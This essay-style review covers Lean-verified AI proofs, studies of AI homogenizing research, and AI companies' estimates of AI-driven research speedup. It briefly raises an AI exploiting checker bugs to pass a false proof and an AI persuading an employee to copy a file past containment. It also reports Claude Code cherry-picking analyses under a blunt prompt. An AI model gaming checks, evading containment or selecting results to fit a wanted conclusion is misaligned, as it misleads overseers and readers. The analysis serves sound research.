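Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 formalised theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be so laborious that few people tried. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was 500,000 lines long.

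Anthropic's AI formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The line count overstates the achievement because AI-written proofs tend to be bloated, but the AI did save time. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, congratulated Anthropic on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

Formalisation leaves people much less to check. They no longer have to read the proof, but they still have to make sure that the computer checked the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four steps this took for the Riemann hypothesis.

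1. Experts confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained one that specialists had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the statement Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the proof itself.

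The fourth step guards against a faulty checker. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its logical reliability, and an AI under pressure to produce a proof might find another. But a false proof would have to get past several separately written programs. For two of them, there is also a formal proof, assuming only standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

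Rubinstein used Claude Code to check Claude's own proof. The lack of independence matters little here, because Rubinstein published the scripts and other people got the same result with their own set-ups. In conceptual research, having Claude check its own work would be a poor substitute for an independent review.

Software can't do the first step. Buzzard gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, although nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept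 a trivial proof of a statement that looks important.

People can also assume that a computer has checked more than it has. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the whole paper, but a hurried reader could easily have thought so.

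Tao and others have helped set up a public registry of Lean proofs for this reason. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things to check: that the proofs pass Lean's checker, that they add no extra assumptions, and that the formal statements mean what the informal ones do. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to formalising the whole subject but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

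Mathematicians can also use a proof checker on their own ideas. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Mitchell Taylor uses Lean to improve his research and explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. This fits the definition of amplification better than most of the famous proofs do, because the mathematician still has the idea and writes the argument, while the AI does the tedious translation that lets a computer look for gaps. One person's report can't establish how much this helps, but a mathematician who learns where an argument fails gets feedback that researchers working on uncheckable questions seldom get.

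### Knowing that a result is true and knowing why

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long. It proves exactly the same theorems as the 17-million-line version and passed the same kinds of checks. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need more than 46 years to read the first version and about 11 weeks to read the second.

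The shorter version made mathematicians hardly any more certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because they already had excellent grounds for believing it, but it improved their chance of finding out why it is true. Length is still an imperfect guide to how well a version helps with that. Sernau's team also posted an edition meant to be readable, and at about 300,000 lines it is four times as long as the compact one.

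An explanation in ordinary mathematical language has taken longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The formal proof shows that the whole argument works, but in late November the guide was still a draft with a list of things to write up.

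Something similar happened with OpenAI's October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. In messages Aaronson shared on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

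Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction was for, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She still suspected there might be another proof, based on an idea she considers more natural. AI was helping her read, while she used her own judgment about what a good explanation should look like. She could imagine a mathematical future that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. But someone who relies on an AI for every explanation has no guarantee that the explanations are right, even when a computer has checked the theorem.

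For many purposes, such as engineering, it is enough to know that a theorem is true without knowing the proof. Alignment researchers more often need to know why it is true, because they want to predict whether a method that works on today's systems will work on a more capable one. If they know which assumptions the method depends on, they can look for where those assumptions fail. A theorem applies only to systems that meet its stated conditions, and someone has to work out whether the next system does.

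### Which parts of alignment could have a checker

The best argument for formal checking in alignment is that nobody has to trust the author of a proof. If the checker is sound, it will reject any invalid proof a dishonest AI submits, and a valid proof is valid whatever the AI's intentions. Researchers could therefore use the work of an AI whose honesty they doubt wherever they can state exactly what they want. This would remove one of the main obstacles to amplification for that part of the work.

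Some parts of alignment look suitable for formal proof. Researchers might prove that a containment program lets an AI send data only through an approved channel, or that a monitoring system records every command. They might also bound how a small neural network behaves over a specified range of inputs. They can also prove theorems about oversight methods, for example about whether an honest debater has a winning strategy under idealised rules. Most projects of this kind used to be impractical because formal proofs took too much work to write, but the drop from 20 work-years to 11 days suggests that many could now be feasible.

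A proof checker takes the statement to be proved as given, but in alignment the difficulty is often in writing that statement. Experts have long agreed on a precise form of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a comparably precise statement that an AI system does what its users intend. Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacked the necessary definitions. A statement about human intentions would have to define harm, deception and consent, and like Ashby's three conditions for a good society, it could leave out something that mattered.

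Proofs about containment have a narrower version of this problem. A theorem about a program describes an idealised computer. It doesn't cover a hardware fault, or an employee whom the AI persuades to copy a file, unless someone modelled these possibilities. The theorem could still be valuable because it would let the security team concentrate on the hardware and the employees.

The argument that AI-assisted reasoning counts as intelligence amplification seems stronger than the argument against it for particular components of alignment, but weaker for alignment as a whole. Formal checking could take over a lot of tedious and error-prone review, but people would still have to decide which properties are worth proving and whether those properties together would make a system safe. Those decisions require research judgment, and faster proofs don't make them easier.

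People would also have to read the definitions, which can run to thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is the right one is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, since a badly garbled version would probably be false. But a safety statement that is wrong because it requires too little would be easier to prove, so a successful proof would offer no such reassurance. Someone would have to read the definitions line by line, and Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully read those for the 26 exceptional groups in Axiom's list.

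## Studies of whether AI makes conclusions more alike

The last of the four tests is whether people who use AI share more mistakes than people who don't. If they do, five people checking a safety proposal with the same AI may catch few more mistakes than one person would.

AI could make people's work more alike in two ways. Homogenization is a narrowing of the range of ideas, methods or conclusions across people who use similar AI systems. Correlated error happens when many people make the same mistake because they share a source. Either can occur without the other. Ten researchers might write very similar papers that are all correct, or analyse a dataset in ten different ways but all rely on the same wrong figure from an AI. Most experiments so far measure homogenization, which is easier to measure because researchers can compare texts without knowing the right answer.

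### Nine opinions or one good answer

Suppose nine reviewers have to decide whether a proposal is sound. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least five of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to 9, which is about 0.90.

Now suppose all nine adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each reviewer improves by ten percentage points, but the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, so it makes twice as many wrong decisions as before. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of independent reviewers.

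| Reviewers | Majority is right | All of them are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 3% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.002% |
| 25 | 98% | practically never |
| Any number who copy the AI | 80% | 20% |

The last column matters when one reviewer who notices a flaw can prove it to the others. Nine independent reviewers would all be wrong about one proposal in 50,000, whereas nine who copy the AI would all be wrong about one in five, and none of them would have a reason to object.

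Copying the AI's answers only some of the time still causes most of the loss in group accuracy that copying all of them would. If each reviewer adopts the AI's answer for a random half of the proposals, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time. If the AI instead replaces one of the nine reviewers and the other eight never see its answer, the majority is right 91 per cent of the time, slightly more often than without the AI.

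Real reviewers have read the same papers and share some mistakes, so 90 per cent is optimistic. A good enough AI would also reverse the result, since nine people who copy an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time will be right more often than the majority of nine independent reviewers. But none of them would object in the 5 per cent of cases where the AI is wrong. Few studies have tested group accuracy directly, and the 2023 forecasting experiment that compared crowds with different AI assistants reached no firm conclusion.

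### Stories and essays

Much of the concern about homogenization goes back to Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. In their experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

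Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how suitable and publishable the story was. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where identical texts score 100, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.9 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five brought it 0.7 points closer. These shifts are small, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only about 8 points. Access to more ideas made little difference, perhaps because all the ideas came from the same model.

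*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model would help. The study analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some had no AI, some had a single assistant, and others had both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which gave different kinds of advice. On the argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

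Essays improved by similar amounts with one AI assistant or two. Their ideas were slightly more alike with one assistant than with none (0.748 compared with 0.735, where 1 means identical), a difference that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. With two assistants, the figure was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. However, the difference between one assistant and two could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.065), and people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

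Kumar and colleagues changed the number of models and their roles together, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Among the people with a single assistant, some had Claude and others had GPT, yet their ideas still became more alike. Researchers in a field might therefore converge even if they choose different companies' models, unless each person consults more than one model or gives the models different roles.

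The instructions people give an AI may also matter. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, each in three ways. For one rewrite, they asked it only to improve the essay. For another, they asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and connect the paragraphs more logically. For the third, they let it rewrite the essay in any way. GPT-5 then scored all the versions on five features. The table shows how the variance of those scores changed, so a negative figure means that the essays became more alike.

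| Feature | Vague request to improve | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Specific instructions reversed the effect on depth of argument for both essay topics. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it, but depth was the only one of the five features that reversed. The large fall in the first row is also mostly an improvement, because the differences disappeared as badly organised essays got better. With the vague request, the least coherent third of the essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the most coherent third rose from 3.5 to 4.1.

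No students used AI in this study, and a student using it might have rejected half its changes. The scores also measure an argument's depth, regardless of what it argues. If GPT-5-mini had added the same counterargument to every essay on the electoral college, the essays would have become more alike in content even as their depth scores became more varied. The result is a reason to write careful prompts, but weak evidence that they keep people's ideas different.

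### Forty analyses of one dataset

Unlike essay writing, research usually ends in a verdict on a hypothesis. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, because analysts can reasonably disagree about which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical model to use.

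In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the task 20 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts. Each time, the agent planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion without human involvement. For most comparisons of method, the researchers used 20 of the 73 human teams, chosen at random.

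| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Typical overlap between two analyses | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Analyses with no statistically clear effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Found support for the hypothesis | 8 of 72 teams | 2 of 20 runs | 3 of 20 runs |

Overlap here means the number of methodological choices that two analyses share, divided by the number of distinct choices that appear in either. If two analyses make ten choices each and share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67.

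By number of analyses, Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it, which is how Alizadeh and colleagues describe the results. By overlap, Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams, and Codex was much more uniform. Both agents also varied less in which countries they included, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams. A quarter of the sampled teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of Claude Code's runs and one of Codex's did.

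The two agents' analyses overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human analyses (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). A person would therefore have provided a more independent check on either agent's methods than the other agent would.

For most outcomes, the agents' estimates were close to the human teams'. The main exception was a composite score of support for social policy, where both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. This is consistent with a shared error, but it may not be one, because nobody knows the true answer.

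Alizadeh and colleagues then tried to bias the agents. In one version, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but their estimates stayed the same and their verdicts changed by no more than chance could explain. In a blunter version, the researchers told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then found support for the hypothesis in 18 runs out of 20, up from 2. Its estimates hardly changed, with 26 per cent significantly negative, up from 19 per cent. Codex found support in 5 runs, up from 3.

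Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Such a rule might be that the hypothesis has support if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Eleven of Claude Code's plans contained a decision rule under the neutral prompt, and eight did under the blunt one.

That explanation seems incomplete. Under the blunt prompt, 18 runs found support but only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Claude Code quoted its planned rule in only two of the 20 conclusions. Writing down a rule in advance probably isn't enough unless someone other than the agent applies it.

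Claude Code was following instructions, so it did not mislead its user, but the analyses could mislead a reader who sees only their conclusions. If 18 of 20 analyses agree despite using different methods, the result looks robust, and the reader cannot tell that one sentence in the prompt produced the agreement. A company that wanted evidence that its system was safe could easily commission such a set of analyses.

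Few researchers would ask so openly for the answer they want. The prompt that only stated a belief is closer to ordinary practice, and it had little effect. The large change also occurred in only one agent, on one dataset. Since no people took part, the experiment can't show whether human teams using these agents would reach more similar conclusions. The teams might give the agents more varied instructions than Alizadeh and colleagues did, or they might all accept the first plan the agent suggests.

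### Millions of papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, examines what happens when scientists adopt AI. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent.

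Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.4 years sooner. The researchers measured the range of topics by how widely the embeddings of sampled papers spread. AI papers covered a range about 4.6 per cent narrower than other papers, and the range was narrower in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

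The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that AI needed large datasets, so scientists who used it gathered around subjects that had them. Similarly, if AI help is most useful for alignment questions with a benchmark, the questions that nobody can measure could attract less work.

The 4.6 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole covers fewer topics. Adding a narrow set of papers to a literature can't reduce what it already covers. AI narrows science only if the people who use it would otherwise have studied more varied topics, and a database of published papers doesn't record that.

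The output figures have a similar problem, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can still differ in funding, colleagues and ambition. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. A funder could find out more by giving AI tools to a random half of the laboratories that applied for them, then comparing the two groups' research topics a few years later.

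Most of the AI in these papers was also conventional machine learning, such as software that classifies images. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary. They left out computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment. A chatbot can discuss a subject that has no dataset, so researchers using current tools may be less drawn to subjects with plentiful data.

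Scientists might not notice if their field became narrower. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, Messeri and Crockett warn that AI tools may create "illusions of understanding" by narrowing the methods and theories that researchers explore. Researchers could test thousands of hypotheses with AI and believe they had covered a subject thoroughly, when they had covered only the hypotheses that AI is good at testing. This effect is a possibility, not a measured result, but something similar happened with the short stories. Doshi and Hauser's raters found the AI-assisted stories more novel, although the stories as a group were less varied.

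Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives AI tools as one of the causes. From 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, but it still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

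These totals don't measure whether the papers are more alike. But having so many papers makes it harder to keep up by reading, so more scientists will probably rely on AI summaries. If most scientists use the same few models, they will overlook whatever those models leave out, even if the papers themselves are varied.

### A small field that consults the same models

None of these studies tested alignment researchers, and the effects on writing were small. Experts also start with more views of their own than people writing a story for an online study. These studies therefore don't show that AI has already made alignment research uniform.

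A small field has less room for error because it may have nobody working on an unfashionable idea. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, each with a 1 per cent chance of choosing a neglected approach. The chance that nobody chooses it is about 13 per cent. If AI advice steers people towards popular topics and halves each person's chance, the figure rises to 37 per cent. In a field of 2,000, somebody would almost certainly try the approach in either case.

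If three people reviewing a proposal all copy an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is correct slightly more often than if they had judged independently (80 per cent of the time instead of 78). But the chance that all three are wrong rises from 3 per cent to 20. In alignment, this increase usually matters more than the gain in majority accuracy, because one person who finds a flaw can often demonstrate it.

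The earlier experiment on AI safety problems suggests that a second model's errors would overlap more with the first model's than a person's would, so asking a second model may be a weaker precaution than asking a person.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

A field could also coordinate the suggestions that AI gives its members. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, first asked a small Claude model to propose one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on a short biography and the titles of their papers. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate suggestions, and both pairs of suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

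For the main test, they used more detailed public profiles of 95 researchers. The model proposed five directions for each person and scored how well each direction fitted them. The system then chose one per person by maximising

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen.

For example, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66. One with a slightly worse fit of 0.77 but a lower similarity of 0.50 scores 0.67, so the system ranks it higher.

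The average similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbour was 0.704 with the simple method from the first test. Choosing the best-fitting of the five directions for each person lowered it to 0.663, and adding the penalty for similarity lowered it to 0.608 with almost no loss of fit. Without the penalty, using a stronger Claude model to write the directions made them more alike, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

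In a test by Xu and colleagues, 16 AI researchers compared sets of suggestions without knowing which method had produced them, and more often preferred the spread-out sets. But the 95 researchers never used the system, and a model judged whether the directions suited them. A direction that suits a researcher may also not be important enough to pursue. An alignment funder could run something similar because the field is small enough for one organisation to keep track of, but it would have to avoid letting one model's judgements of fit shape the whole field.

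AI can also check published work. Alizadeh and colleagues asked the two agents to reproduce 72 figures from the paper that had inspired the immigration project. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69 per cent of them and Codex for 78 per cent. With the original code, both reproduced the results exactly, apart from one mismatch that they traced to a misprint in the published table. Few people have time to repeat a published analysis, so automated checks like this could catch mistakes that would otherwise spread.

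Alignment teams could also use the exercise with planted flaws, suggested earlier as a test of unaided skill, to measure how independent their members' judgments are. They could calculate how often two members miss the same flaw and check whether this happens more often after members have seen the AI's review. On real proposals, members could record their verdicts before conferring or consulting an AI, and the AI's answer would then count as one more vote.

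## Records and surveys from inside AI companies

No experiment so far has followed AI researchers through months of ordinary work, but AI companies have records of that work. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, and OpenAI published some of its own. These records cover far more research than any trial could, but they have no control group, and the companies decide how much the public sees.

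### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

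METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which means a year of progress equals about 23 months at the earlier rate.

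| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the whole change to a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

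Readers can't check most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that it had cut confidential details that might speed up its competitors, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures alone are compatible with anything from a very slight acceleration to nearly a threefold one, so anyone who gives a narrower range is relying on METR's judgment.

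Anthropic was more cautious in the public version of its August risk report than in the private one. It told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

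### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which

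software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have made progress about 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for a little under half of the gain. This conclusion depends on whether Anthropic really expanded its research compute in step with its researchers' speed, though Tadepalli says it doesn't depend on this exact equation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that only the growth of labour accelerated, and takes the result as evidence against a severe compute bottleneck so far. The two agree about how research works, and Anthropic could settle which assumption about its compute is correct.

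Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Cotra allows a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute to find better methods, and if compute and labour matter equally, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final rough estimate of the speedup is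 a factor of ten.

The squaring makes that figure very sensitive to the initial estimate of overall acceleration. With the half-and-half split, an acceleration of 1.9 requires nearly eight times the labour, but METR's alternative figure of 1.4 requires only about three times. Cotra says the figure of ten is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. That agreement would be stronger evidence if staff reports were reliable.

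All these estimates also describe a company's output. AECI would rise faster whether the company's researchers had become much better thinkers or had handed most of their work to Claude.

### What Anthropic's staff say about their own speed

The reported gains have grown quickly. A forum post by wunan quotes a description of one Anthropic system card (a document published with a new model) in which heavy users estimated a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Anthropic reported a 4x gain for Mythos. By comparison, technical workers in METR's survey from earlier in 2026 expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

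In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks what the fourfold figure means. On a straightforward reading, having AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, writing and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An employee who now writes code four times as fast but thinks no faster might still answer "four". If coding was half of their work, the same employee might answer "1.6" when asked about their whole job, because doing half the work four times as fast makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast.

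Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also cited a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, to support its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR's May review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers, and pointed to METR's earlier research on how badly people estimate AI's effect on them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

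METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It also objected that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which Anthropic had published.

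Employee surveys can overstate or understate AI's benefits. The developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but were slower, while employees may give low answers if they know that a high one could trigger expensive safety rules. A company can still track change by asking the same people the same questions every few months, though their idea of working without AI will get vaguer each time.

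### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Amdahl's law applies here as it did to Licklider's clerical work. If a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the day's work takes four and a half hours. The researcher is then about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double their speed.

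Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the true figure is higher. The calculation above assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If that were so, researchers who finished twice as much research would write only twice as much code, but Anthropic observed an eightfold rise. Either researchers are finding worthwhile uses for the extra code or they are writing a lot that they don't need.

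Kwa starts with the first possibility, using a standard economic model in which the value of research depends on code *C* and other work *N*:

value = *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5

The exponents reflect the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. In this model, doubling the code always raises value by about 41 per cent, so extra code still adds value, but each additional line adds less.

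The answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, because two effects nearly cancel when code output rises eightfold. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their day on it, so an eightfold rise means that AI has made coding much faster and freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their day coding, so the same rise needs a smaller speed-up per hour. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code.

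Doubts about the code itself weaken the estimate more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's middle figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 times as much real code, for which the basic model gives a gain of 2.1. Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush suggests in a comment on the draft that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and a gain of 1.6.

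| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Gain for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Each project needs a fixed amount of code, and AI writes it 8 times as fast | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| All the extra code is as good as the old | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. They may code too much because coding with AI is fun, or because everyone can see how much code they contribute. Kwa acknowledges this possibility and the disagreement within METR, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

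Rush's figures seem at least as plausible as Kwa's, so the gain seems to be somewhere around two, and there is no good way to narrow that down from a count of lines. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having people grade a sample of old and new code for usefulness without knowing when it was written.

If researchers became 2.8 times as fast but research compute stayed the same, the company's overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. By the same formula, doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to become 3.5 times as fast.

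Kwa quotes a more revealing statement from Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, that the acceleration is "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Faster coding can help a team find more ideas that work by letting it try more of them, even if it is no better at choosing which to try. This helps alignment researchers much less if they can't tell whether an attempt succeeded.

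### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI has published records of the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

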